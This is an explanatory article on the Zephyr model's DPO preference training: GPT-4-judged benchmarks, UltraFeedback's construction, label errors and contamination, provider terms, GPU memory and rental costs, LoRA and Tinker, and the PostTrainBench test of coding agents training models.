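GPT-4 also marked the two chat tests. MT-Bench has 160 questions, arranged in two-turn conversations, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The original AlpacaEval has 805 questions, and for each one GPT-4 chooses between the model's answer and one from an older OpenAI model.

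| Model | Weights | Last stage of training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | DPO on AI feedback | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Xwin-LM | 7 billion | PPO on AI feedback | 6.19 | 87.8% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70 billion | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| WizardLM | 70 billion | SFT | 7.71 | Not given |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not public | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| Claude 2 | Not public | RLHF | 8.06 | 91.4% |
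| GPT-4 | Not public | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.3% |

On MT-Bench, Zephyr beat Llama 2-Chat, a model with ten times as many weights that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr scored two points lower than Llama 2-Chat, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models at mathematics and coding.

Much of this performance came from Mistral's base model and GPT-3.5's dialogues rather than from DPO. When Tunstall and colleagues tested the model after SFT alone, it already scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, close to Llama 2-Chat's 6.86. One pass of DPO raised the score to 7.00 but moved the AlpacaEval result only from 85.7 to 86.1 percent, a change smaller than the margin of error. Two further passes raised the results to the 7.34 and 90.6 percent in the table, even though the model could already rank almost all its training comparisons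 correctly after the first.

The team also gave the model a second round of SFT, using UltraFeedback's top-rated answers. Its MT-Bench score fell to 6.19, so imitating good answers did not work as well as contrasting them with worse ones. When the team skipped SFT and went straight to DPO, the score was 4.76. That model had not learned the format of a conversation and, after answering a question, kept printing the markers that open each speaker's turn.

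In one of the paper's examples, a start-up invests $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second. The SFT model gave the total as $16,000, and the DPO model gave the correct $12,000. Tunstall and colleagues say they hand-picked this example. They also left safety out of the project. When they asked for a scam text message, both models wrote one, though the DPO model added a disclaimer.

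### How GPT-4's ratings became comparisons

UltraFeedback came from a different group, based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) called data the "first and primary issue" holding back preference training in open models. Human comparisons took time and money to collect, and the public datasets were small or limited to particular tasks.

The 63,967 prompts came from six public collections. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and 10,000 from UltraChat. The prompts also included all the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

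Four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to Pythia-12B and included several families in more than one size, such as Llama 2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Models from one family tend to write alike, so the same style appeared in both good and bad answers. This made a model trained on the ratings less likely to learn style instead of quality. Each answering model also received a randomly chosen principle to follow, which added variety.

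GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities: following the instruction, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness. It had to give reasons for its ratings. The prompt included a description of each score and all four answers, so that GPT-4 would judge them by the same standard. In a separate request for each answer, GPT-4 wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

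DPO needs pairs of answers, so Tunstall and colleagues had to convert the ratings into pairs. Suppose the average ratings for a prompt are 4.75 for answer A, 4.25 for B, 2.75 for C and 1.75 for D. They report that they took the answer with the highest average, A, as the preferred one and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three, rather than always using D, because they wanted more variety and a harder task. The conversion discards the size of the difference, so DPO treats a half-point win over B the same as a three-point win over D. Cui and colleagues kept this information when they trained a reward model on the ratings, by requiring a wider gap between its scores when GPT-4's ratings were further apart.

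### How far GPT-4 can stand in for people

Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs of answers, 100 of them from UltraFeedback, and compared their judgments with GPT-4's. Counting ties, GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7 percent of the time on average, while guessing would give 33 percent. The students agreed with each other between 55 and 58 percent of the time, so by this measure GPT-4 was as good a labeller as another student.

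After training on UltraFeedback alone, the reward model picked the answer that people had preferred in 66.8 percent of cases, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Adding human comparisons from three of those sources raised the average to 71.0 percent, but almost all of the gain came from better accuracy on those three. Accuracy on the fourth, WebGPT, which contributed no training data, rose only from 65.1 to 65.2 percent.

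GPT-4 can agree with people on average and still make large errors on particular kinds of question. Cui and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-weight model with PPO and had both GPT-4 and people compare it with rivals. Its average win rate was 67.3 percent according to GPT-4 and 64.3 percent according to people. On prompts from UltraChat, however, GPT-4 gave it a win rate of 61 percent and people gave it 46. On another set, GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower than people's. Each of these figures is based on at most 100 pairs, so chance may explain some of the difference.

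Model judges also have systematic biases, such as favouring an answer because of its position. Cui and colleagues tested SteamSHP, an open model that reads two answers together and names the better one. On comparisons about helpfulness, it agreed with people's choices 72 percent of the time when the answer they preferred came first, and 39 percent when it came second. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results cancels out this bias.

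A judge's bias towards long answers or a familiar style is harder to remove, because changing the order of the answers doesn't affect it. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is known to favour models trained on its own output, and wordy answers even when they may be wrong. In their project, GPT-4 rated the training data and marked both chat tests. If GPT-4 overvalued length, Zephyr would have learned to write longer answers and then received higher marks for them. Zephyr also did better than the other 7-billion-weight chat models in the comparison on multiple-choice tests, which need no judge. That is some reassurance about its knowledge and reasoning, but such tests don't measure how well a model converses.

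Safety was not one of the four qualities that GPT-4 rated. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, tested the effect on the comparisons by scoring 500 UltraFeedback pairs with other models. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the preferred answer about 74 percent of the time. A scorer trained on safety judgments agreed only 45.2 percent of the time, slightly less than chance. Someone who trains on these pairs because they are free may not know that they favor helpfulness over safety.

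### Errors in the ratings

Within weeks of Zephyr's release, Argilla, a company that makes tools for inspecting data, found a fault in the model's preference data by sorting the preferred answers by score and reading those at the top. Some had the maximum overall score of 10 even though the accompanying critique was harsh. Argilla traced the problem to about 2,000 examples and reported it. In the meantime, it rebuilt the comparisons using the average of the four separate ratings for each answer, which changed the preferred answer for about half of the prompts.

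This conflicts with the Zephyr paper, in which Tunstall and colleagues say they had already used the averages. According to Argilla, the Zephyr team had used the overall scores that accompanied the critiques. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also describes the paired dataset as built on overall scores, and half of the preferred answers could hardly have changed if Argilla had used the same method as Zephyr. The Zephyr paper is therefore probably wrong about how the team chose its preferred answers.

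Two thousand faulty scores are too few to explain a change in half of about 64,000 prompts, so most of the difference must come from the two ways of asking GPT-4 for a rating, including how each handles ties. Cui and colleagues suspected the overall scores were less consistent because GPT-4 had judged each answer without seeing the others.

Argilla then trained a model called Notus on the rebuilt comparisons, keeping everything else the same as for Zephyr. This early attempt at better curation had little measurable effect. Notus won 91.4 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval to Zephyr's 90.6, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench to Zephyr's 7.34. Perhaps many of the swapped answers were about equally good, or perhaps these tests were too coarse to detect an improvement.

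Zephyr's TruthfulQA score was the best of any 7-billion-weight model in the paper, but the model's training data contained prompts from the test. Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, pointed this out on a Hugging Face forum (natolambert, *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*). Cui and colleagues had checked their prompts against only three chat benchmarks and had advised users to check for others. Argilla admitted that it had missed the overlap too. Argilla and AllenAI, a research institute, have since published cleaned versions of the data (YodelJudo, *TruthfulQA contamination*).

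In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues ran an independent reward model over UltraFeedback and other open datasets. In UltraFeedback and three of the others, its scores matched the recorded preference in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Some of the mismatches will be the reward model's own mistakes or near-ties, which are bound to occur when the rejected answer is picked at random. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other at about the same rate. Researchers still use UltraFeedback heavily, and *PLC-DPO* (2026), a paper on training with unreliable labels, uses Hugging Face's paired version with its labels as supplied.

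### Whether providers allow it

OpenAI's *Business terms* (August 2023), which predate Zephyr, barred customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. They made exceptions for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models and for models that classify or organise data, provided the customer did not distribute them. A reward model that a company keeps to itself might fall under the exception for classifiers, but a public chat model would not.

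The restriction remained in 2026. OpenAI's Terms of Use for individuals, in effect since January 1 according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use*, forbid people to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", although users own that output. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same rule. The individual terms also prohibit automated extraction of outputs, so a team that wants a quarter of a million ratings needs the paid API. OpenAI's Services Agreement covers API use and bans the development of competing models "except for a Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, refer customers to these agreements and add no rule about training on outputs. Other large laboratories also restrict competing uses, some more broadly.

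These clauses make no exception for research or non-commercial work. OpenAI's *Education terms* repeat the ban word for word, so it would be hard to argue that OpenAI overlooked universities. The ban's reach depends on whether a model "competes", which the clauses leave open. A student who trains a small model on GPT-4's ratings, measures how it changed and deletes it has a good case that the model competes with nobody. The case is weaker for a university that publishes a publicly downloadable general assistant, since a free model can take customers from a paid one.

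OpenAI's terms of use are a contract with the account holder, so someone who only downloads ratings may be in a different position from the group that queried GPT-4 to collect them. Argilla released Notus under the MIT licence, which also covers Zephyr and allows commercial use. The licence passes on whatever rights the publisher has, but it cannot release a user from a promise the user made to OpenAI.

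An open-weight judge with a permissive licence removes much of this difficulty. The MIT and Apache licences do not restrict how people use a model's output, but some open-weight models have other licences. Djuhera and colleagues labelled the prompts in their five datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and Meta's licence for that model includes a condition on the names of models trained with its output.

Replacing the judge also leaves restricted output in the rest of the data. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard wrote some of UltraFeedback's answers, and GPT-3.5 wrote all of UltraChat. To avoid restricted output entirely, a team would also have to generate new demonstrations and answers. Even then, its open judge may have learned from comparisons that GPT-4 labelled, in which case it would pass on some of GPT-4's biases, whatever the licence allowed.

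### What came after

Later work replaced parts of Zephyr's recipe. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* keeps UltraFeedback's prompts, but the model being trained writes two new answers to each, and PairRM, a small open model, picks the better one. Djuhera and colleagues trained the same two models separately on UltraFeedback and on newer sets of synthetic comparisons, such as Tülu 3's. The newer sets gave better average results.

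Preference training has become one of many stages in training frontier models. In a November 2026 talk, Lambert traces the change from InstructGPT's three steps, through recipes that added verifiable rewards in 2024, to DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, which made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage. In the 2026 recipe he describes, developers train a separate specialist model for each field, then use all the specialists to teach one final model by correcting its answers. Xiaomi introduced this method with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. Frontier post-training now takes far more computing power than the few dozen GPU-hours used for Zephyr. An estimate that Lambert reproduces puts post-training and reinforcement learning at 55 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power in late 2026, up from 5 percent in early 2024.

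This recipe still uses Zephyr's central idea of learning from a stronger model, but the specialist models belong to the developer, who can decide what they should be good at. Tunstall and colleagues had to accept GPT-4's preferences as they were. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so Zephyr's comparisons ultimately drew on human judgments that OpenAI had already paid for. That made labelling cheap for anyone who later wanted roughly what GPT-4 preferred. The clinic that wants earlier referrals to a nurse could use the same method and replace Cui and colleagues' four qualities with its own criteria, but it would still need a nurse to check GPT-4's ratings.

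## The memory and cost of training an eight-billion-parameter model

Zephyr's DPO runs took only two to four hours, but Tunstall and colleagues used 16 A100s, data-centre GPUs that few individuals own. Someone with a single card has to consider memory before speed, because a run that needs more memory than the card has will stop with an error, while a slow card only makes the run take longer. The memory needed depends mainly on the number of weights, also called parameters. This section uses a model with 8 billion parameters, slightly larger than Zephyr, as its example.

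### Sixteen bytes per weight

Each weight normally takes two bytes, so the model takes 16 GB, and a graphics card with slightly more memory than that can run it. Training requires storing several more numbers for each weight. One is the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into updates, also keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares.

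Most programs also keep a second, more precise copy of the weights, an arrangement called mixed-precision training. In the usual two-byte format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. A typical DPO update is around a hundred times smaller, so without the precise copy, rounding would erase most updates.

| What the GPU holds | Bytes per weight | For 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
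| Weights | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 16 GB |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's average of gradients | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's average of squared gradients | 4 | 32 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

Training therefore takes eight times as much memory as running the model, not counting the memory needed to process text. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, training all of a model's weights usually takes about ten times as many GPUs as generating text with it.

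The 128 GB are enough for SFT. DPO also needs the reference model, which adds 16 GB, for a total of 144 GB. The reference model never changes, so it has no gradients or averages to store. A program can avoid the extra 16 GB by computing the reference model's probabilities for every answer once, saving them and removing the model from memory. TRL offers this as an option.

PPO needs far more memory than DPO because it uses four networks. According to *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (Alibaba's ROLL Team, 2025), training updates the language model and the value function, while the reference model and the reward model only process the answers. If all four have 8 billion weights, the first two take 128 GB each and the other two 16 GB each, for a total of 288 GB. GRPO has no value function, so it needs 160 GB. Replacing its reward model with an automatic check reduces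 that to 144 GB, the same as DPO.

### How LoRA and QLoRA shrink the total

Most of the 128 GB is there because every weight changes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the weights and trains a small addition to them. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, or matrices, and LoRA replaces each matrix *W* with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, α is a fixed scaling factor and *r*, the rank, sets how thin they are. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, *B* has 4,096 rows and 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they contain 262,000, or one sixty-fourth as many. *B* starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model.

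Thinking Machines Lab counted 0.70 billion trainable parameters when LoRA is applied at rank 256 to every matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open-weight model of this size. The count is proportional to the rank, so rank 32 has about 88 million, which take 1.4 GB at 16 bytes each. With the 16 GB of frozen weights, the total is roughly 17 GB, compared with 128 GB for ordinary training.

DPO with LoRA doesn't need a second copy of the model, because the model with its adapter switched off serves as the reference. This works only if the frozen weights are those of the SFT model. Someone who also used LoRA for SFT has to merge that first adapter into the weights before starting DPO.

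The same technique saves even more memory in PPO. If the reward model and the value function are also LoRA additions to the same frozen model, all four networks share 16 GB of weights, and the total falls from 288 GB to about 19 GB. A public reward model built on a different model can't share those weights, so using one requires extra memory.

QLoRA goes further by storing each frozen weight in four bits, or half a byte. The 8 billion weights then take 4 GB, and the LoRA addition and some scaling factors bring the total to roughly 6 GB. Programs usually leave the model's input and output tables in the two-byte format, which for Llama 3.1 8B raises the total to about 7 GB. The GPU can't calculate with four-bit weights directly, so it converts them back as needed, which slows training.

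TRL supports both LoRA and QLoRA. According to Hugging Face's comparison of libraries, OpenRLHF, OAT, LLaMA-Factory and torchtune do too. Among the libraries built for large-scale reinforcement learning, veRL and PRIME-RL support LoRA but not QLoRA, and PipelineRL supports neither.

### What the text itself costs

The totals so far leave out activations, the intermediate results that a program saves while processing a text so that it can compute gradients afterwards. The memory they need grows with the number of tokens. To save memory, programs commonly keep only one set of results per layer and recompute the rest, which takes extra time.

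Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers per layer, so this minimum comes to 0.26 MB per token. The output adds 0.51 MB per token, because at each position in the text the model computes a four-byte score for all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. By default, TRL processes eight comparisons at a time and allows up to 1,024 tokens for each prompt and answer combined, so a batch can contain 16,384 tokens and take almost 13 GB. A LoRA run would then need 30 GB, too much for a 24 GB card.

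The usual remedy is to process one comparison at a time and add up the gradients from eight before updating the model. The result is practically the same, and the text needs 1.6 GB of memory instead of 13 GB. Some programs also compute the vocabulary scores in pieces.

Long answers are harder to fit in memory, because a single comparison between two answers of 8,192 tokens contains 16,384 tokens, and the program can't easily divide it. Reasoning models often write answers of this length. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, point out that methods such as GRPO avoid the memory needed for a value function but still compute gradients through the whole of every answer, even when its early part has largely settled whether the result will be right. They cut each answer at a random point, trained only on the tokens before the cut, and gave those tokens more weight to compensate. This greatly reduced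 computation and peak memory, with about the same accuracy as comparable methods.

PPO and GRPO must also generate answers, which is slow because the GPU has to read all 16 GB of weights to produce each token. An A100 reads about 2,000 GB a second, so it can write at most 125 tokens a second when working on a single answer, however fast it calculates. Writing many answers at once is more efficient because they can share each reading of the weights. But the GPU must also store intermediate results for every token written so far. These take up about 0.13 MB per token for this model, or 67 GB for 64 answers of 8,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning on long answers can therefore fill a data-centre card's memory even when LoRA has reduced the memory needed for training. DPO doesn't require this generation step unless the user wants new answers for the comparisons.

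### Which cards are enough

When a run doesn't fit on one GPU, libraries can divide the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages among several GPUs. The table's figures include some memory for processing text of ordinary length.

| Training | Memory before activations | Hardware with enough room |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, all weights | 288 GB | A machine with eight 80 GB GPUs |
| GRPO with a reward model, all weights | 160 GB | Four 80 GB GPUs |
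| DPO, all weights | 144 GB | Four 80 GB GPUs, or one B200 with about 180 GB |
| DPO with LoRA | 17 GB | One 24 GB consumer card |
| DPO with QLoRA | 6 to 7 GB | One 12 GB consumer card |

PyTorch's ready-made recipes for Llama 3.1 8B use one GPU for DPO with LoRA and four for DPO on all weights. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has 24 GB of memory, and its successor, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB. Owners of either card can train an 8-billion-parameter model on comparisons at home with LoRA, and QLoRA makes this possible on much cheaper cards.

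Buying a graphics card makes sense mainly for people who will use it often. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, and shops have often charged more. In July 2026, Beam, a GPU rental company, offered an 80 GB A100 for $1.30 an hour. At that rate, the RTX 5090's list price would have paid for about 1,500 hours on a card with two and a half times the memory. The newer H100 costs more to rent, and Together AI charged between $3.49 and $3.99 an hour for one in April, according to Wyse (2026), a site that tracks software prices.

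### The price of a run and of a study

Suppose someone repeats Zephyr's DPO stage with LoRA, making three passes through 64,000 comparisons. If each prompt and answer together have 500 tokens, each comparison has 1,000 and the whole run has 192 million. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that an A100 with well-tuned software trains an 8-billion-weight model on 14 million tokens an hour. The reference model also processes every token, which increases the computation by about half. The run then takes about 21 hours and costs $27.

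The estimate looks optimistic, although Huynh, who works for Beam, calls it conservative. If the program also recomputes activations to save memory, 14 million tokens an hour would take about 60 percent of an A100's theoretical peak speed, and many programs are slower than that. At half the speed, the run costs $54. The estimate can be checked against Zephyr's own runs, which updated all the weights and took between 32 and 64 GPU-hours. At $1.30 an hour, those runs would cost between $42 and $83.

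Most of a project's computing bill may well come from the attempts before the final run. To compare two preference datasets fairly, researchers might try three learning rates on each and repeat every combination with four random seeds, which makes 24 runs. These would cost about $650 to $1,300 with LoRA on a rented A100, or $1,000 to $2,000 with Zephyr's method. Failed runs and evaluation would add to that. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) reports an example from Thinking Machines in which the company's model Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model by itself. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared several methods and corrected its mistakes, which took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426.

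For a team that collects its own comparisons and trains a small model with DPO, these sums are small next to the price of human judgments. Suppose the clinic that wants earlier referrals pays a nurse $45 an hour and the nurse judges 30 pairs an hour. A thousand comparisons then cost $1,500. Three training passes through them, at 1,000 tokens per comparison, would take 20 to 40 minutes on an A100 and cost less than a dollar. Even 24 such runs would cost only about as much as half an hour of the nurse's time.

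### Whether LoRA matches full training

The cheap options are only worth using if LoRA trains models about as well as full fine-tuning does. Researchers disagreed about whether it does when Thinking Machines tested this in 2025. Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition, so that a poorly chosen rate wouldn't put either method at a disadvantage. For SFT, it measured the loss on two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. For reinforcement learning, it used mathematics problems with automatically checked answers.

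On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA with a high enough rank learned as much from each example as full training did and ended at the same loss. Its best learning rate was about ten times higher than for full training, which fits the settings TRL suggests for DPO. Someone who switches to LoRA and keeps the old learning rate could easily conclude that the method is worse.

Thinking Machines Lab also found conditions in which LoRA did fall short:

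- With more data than the added matrices could absorb, learning slowed down, and it slowed sooner at lower ranks. LoRA is therefore a poor choice for anything resembling pretraining.
- With large batches, LoRA sometimes lost more than full training did, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so this may seldom matter.
- Adding LoRA only to the attention matrices, as the original LoRA paper from 2021 had recommended, gave clearly worse results than adding it to the other large matrices, even with the same number of trainable weights.

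In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full training even at rank 1. The team attributes this to how little information a reward contains. They trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, and if each answer yields one bit (right or wrong), the model has 320,000 bits to learn. At rank 1, LoRA has 3 million trainable numbers for Llama 3.1 8B.

None of these experiments used comparisons, but the argument still partly applies. A judgment of which answer is better is also one bit, so Zephyr's 64,000 comparisons contain 64,000 bits of judgment. However, DPO changes the probability of every token in both answers, so a model can also learn their wording, which requires more capacity. A moderate rank is therefore safer for DPO than rank 1.

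Other companies' results agree. Baseten (2025), which runs models for other businesses, trained a model to write clinical notes, using examples with about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At 30,000 examples, LoRA at ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full training, while ranks of 8 and above kept up. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce the Thinking Machines result in TRL and estimates that LoRA needs about 67 percent as much computation as full training. LoRA skips computing gradients for the frozen weights, which is roughly a third of the work, so it saves much more memory than time.

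Both companies that ran experiments have a commercial interest in LoRA, because it lets them serve many customers' models from one copy of the base model's weights. They kept the frozen weights in the usual format, so their results don't show whether QLoRA's four-bit weights reduce quality.

### Tinker: renting the training loop

Someone who rents a GPU must still install software, fit the run into memory and recover from crashes. Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched a service called Tinker in October 2025 to take over that work. The user's program runs on an ordinary computer and sends instructions to the company's GPUs. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the user supplies the data, the training loop, and the loss or rewards, while the service finds GPUs, schedules the work, recovers from failures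 and stores the results.

The user's program controls training through four functions. `sample` generates text, `forward_backward` computes gradients, `optim_step` updates the weights and `save_state` saves the model's progress. In a DPO run, the program gets the reference model's probabilities for a batch of comparisons, calls `forward_backward` with the DPO loss and then `optim_step`, and repeats this for the next batch. For RLHF, the program first calls `sample` to get new answers and scores them with a reward model. The user can change any of these steps without knowing which machines run them.

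Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning from Preferences* gives three starter examples. The simplest uses reinforcement learning on pairs of answers to make a model write shorter replies, a preference so plain that a mistake in the code shows up at once. The second covers the three steps of RLHF, and the third covers DPO.

Tinker charges by the token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* gave these prices for a million tokens in November 2026:

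| Model | Weights | Reading a prompt | Generating text | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.195 | $0.60 | $0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | $0.30 | $0.807 | $1.463 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion, of which 17 billion work on each token | $0.30 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion, of which 104 billion work on each token | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 |

On Tinker, the DPO run with 192 million tokens would cost about $170 on Qwen3-8B, and the study of 24 runs about $4,100, if two passes over the tokens were billed at the training price. This is several times as much as on a rented A100. One pass would cost $84, but the reference model also has to process the tokens, and Tinker can charge the training price for passes that compute no gradients if the training program requests them.

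A user who rents a GPU by the hour also pays for it while looking for a bug or waiting for data to load. Huynh estimates that Tinker becomes cheaper when a rented GPU would be busy less than 40 to 50 percent of the time, but his own figures imply a threshold of about 20 percent for an 8-billion-weight model. Tinker is easier to justify for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would take 5,600 GB in the usual format, so even a LoRA run needs a cluster, whereas Tinker charges $32 per million tokens of training.

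Tinker's main technical limit is that it offers only LoRA, at rank 32 by default. This keeps prices down because many customers can train their own small additions to one shared copy of a model. Customers can download the result and run it elsewhere, but to train on another system they would have to rewrite any code built around Tinker's four functions.

Thinking Machines also decides which models Tinker offers and for how long. On June 12, 2026, it retired 19 of them, including all the Llama models. An older version of its DPO guide starts the example run with Llama 3.2 1B, which Tinker no longer has. The company also removed Llama 3.1 8B and the base version of Qwen3-8B that day, both of which it had used in its LoRA experiments. Researchers can still download those models and repeat the work on other hardware, but a study that depends on Tinker may become impossible to repeat there within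 a year.

### Other hosted services

OpenAI also let customers run DPO on its own models by uploading a file of comparisons, but it is closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new training until January 6, 2027. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and all fine-tuned versions of them will shut down on January 14, according to OpenAI's guide to DPO, so a version trained on the last permitted day would be usable for about a week. Customers can't move their trained models elsewhere because OpenAI has never released the weights.

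OpenAI no longer sells hosted preference training, but it remains easy to buy for open-weight models. In November 2026, Together AI's *Together Post-Training* listed managed SFT and DPO, along with a newer service in which customers write their own training loop, much as on Tinker. Together AI's *Pricing* has separate rates for LoRA and full training, so customers aren't limited to LoRA. Fireworks AI, another hosting company, also has a DPO recipe, described in its *Cookbook*.

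### What academics can use

University researchers usually have some GPUs, but rarely many. The ROLL Team expected most researchers who develop algorithms to have only a limited number, so it designed part of its library for them, and the library can run on a single GPU. By the estimates above, a study of 24 LoRA runs would take between 500 and 1,000 A100-hours. One machine with eight A100s could finish it in three to five days, if no one else in the department needed the machine during that time.

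*Fine-Tuning Open Source Models*, a guide on Stanford's RCpedia by the university's research computing staff, describes a simple project for which Together AI charged less than $5. The staff trained the base version of Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 98,000 Reddit posts to predict which of ten forums each came from, and accuracy rose from 41 to 78 percent. This was supervised training with one-word answers, which are much shorter than the answers in a typical preference comparison. The fine-tuned model was only modestly more accurate than a random forest, an older statistical method, which reached 72 percent after three minutes on an ordinary processor.

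The same guide warns Stanford researchers not to send the university's data to Together AI or Tinker, because neither had an agreement with Stanford. Researchers with restricted data had to use the university's own clusters. By October 2026, Thinking Machines had added audit logs, access controls and private network connections to Tinker, and it promises never to train on customers' data. These features may make an agreement easier to reach, but a university or hospital still has to approve the service. For the clinic, getting permission to upload patients' questions could be harder than paying the bill. An 8-billion-weight model fits on a card in the building, so the clinic could avoid uploading them.

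Grants can cover much of the cost of hosted training. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker: Announcing Research and Teaching Grants* offers $5,000 or more for research projects and $250 per student for teaching. A $5,000 grant would pay for the 24-run study on Qwen3-8B and leave about $900. At Tinker's prices, $250 pays for one DPO run the size of Zephyr's, or for more than 90 runs on a thousand comparisons each. Duke University's *New Grant Funds Hands-On Experience with Large Language Models at Duke* describes a natural language processing course that uses the teaching credits. The company also has a grant programme for safety research (Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions*, last updated August 2026).

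Public programmes also provide computing time. In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, through which researchers can apply to use government and company machines. An award can cover many DPO runs on a small model. PPO on all 8 billion weights is much harder to fit into a shared allocation because each run occupies a whole eight-GPU machine and takes longer when the answers are long.

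## PostTrainBench: AI agents as the training engineers

By late 2025, someone who couldn't write a training script could ask a coding agent to write and run one. A coding agent is a language model that can write files, run commands, read the error messages and try again. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (December 4, 2025) introduced a package of instructions and scripts that lets agents such as Claude Code and Codex run training jobs on rented GPUs. The user types a sentence naming a model and a dataset. The agent then checks the data, picks the hardware, writes the script and shows the plan with an estimated price before it starts the job. In the article's example, SFT of a model with 600 million weights takes about 20 minutes and costs about 30 cents.

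The package also covers DPO and GRPO. For models of 3 to 7 billion weights, the agent uses LoRA, and Hugging Face suggests a budget of $15 to $40. Badly formatted data is the most common cause of failed runs, so the agent can inspect a dataset first for a fraction of a cent. In one sample report, a dataset passes the check for SFT but fails the check for DPO because it has no columns of chosen and rejected answers. The agent can rename those columns if they exist under other names, but the user still has to get the judgments if nobody has compared the answers.

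This handles the routine work, but a training engineer also has to find data, choose a method and work out what to do when the result is disappointing.

### Ten hours, one GPU and no starter code

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether agents can do that part too. Each agent has ten hours to raise a base model's score on a given test, using one H100 GPU and internet access. It gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings. The four base models, which have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, are two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B.

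The seven tests cover school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA), Python programming (HumanEval), function calling (BFCL), health advice (HealthBench) and creative writing (Arena-Hard). Function calling means writing a correct command for another program. Pairing each of the four models with each test gives 28 separate jobs. For comparison, Rank and colleagues also tested the official assistants that the developers had built from the same base models.

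The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to tests on which the makers' own training raised scores less. AIME and GPQA together make up 45 percent of it, and creative writing makes up only 9 percent. An agent could therefore do well overall while doing badly on creative writing, the test where preferences matter most.

In one published log, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write Python. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent searched the web for a dataset, wrote a script for SFT with LoRA and added a filter to remove test problems from the data. Its first run, on 203,178 examples, timed out when it was 38 percent complete, and the agent lost almost six hours. With about four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file and scored 28.7 percent. A last run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3 percent.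 An experienced engineer would probably have estimated the length of the first run before starting it, but the agent recovered without help.

### The first results

Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average of 23.2 percent. The base models scored 7.5 percent before any further training, and the official assistants scored 51.1 percent. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models reached 18.1 percent without further training. Base models often get an answer right but give it in the wrong format, so much of the agents' gains may have come from teaching the right format.

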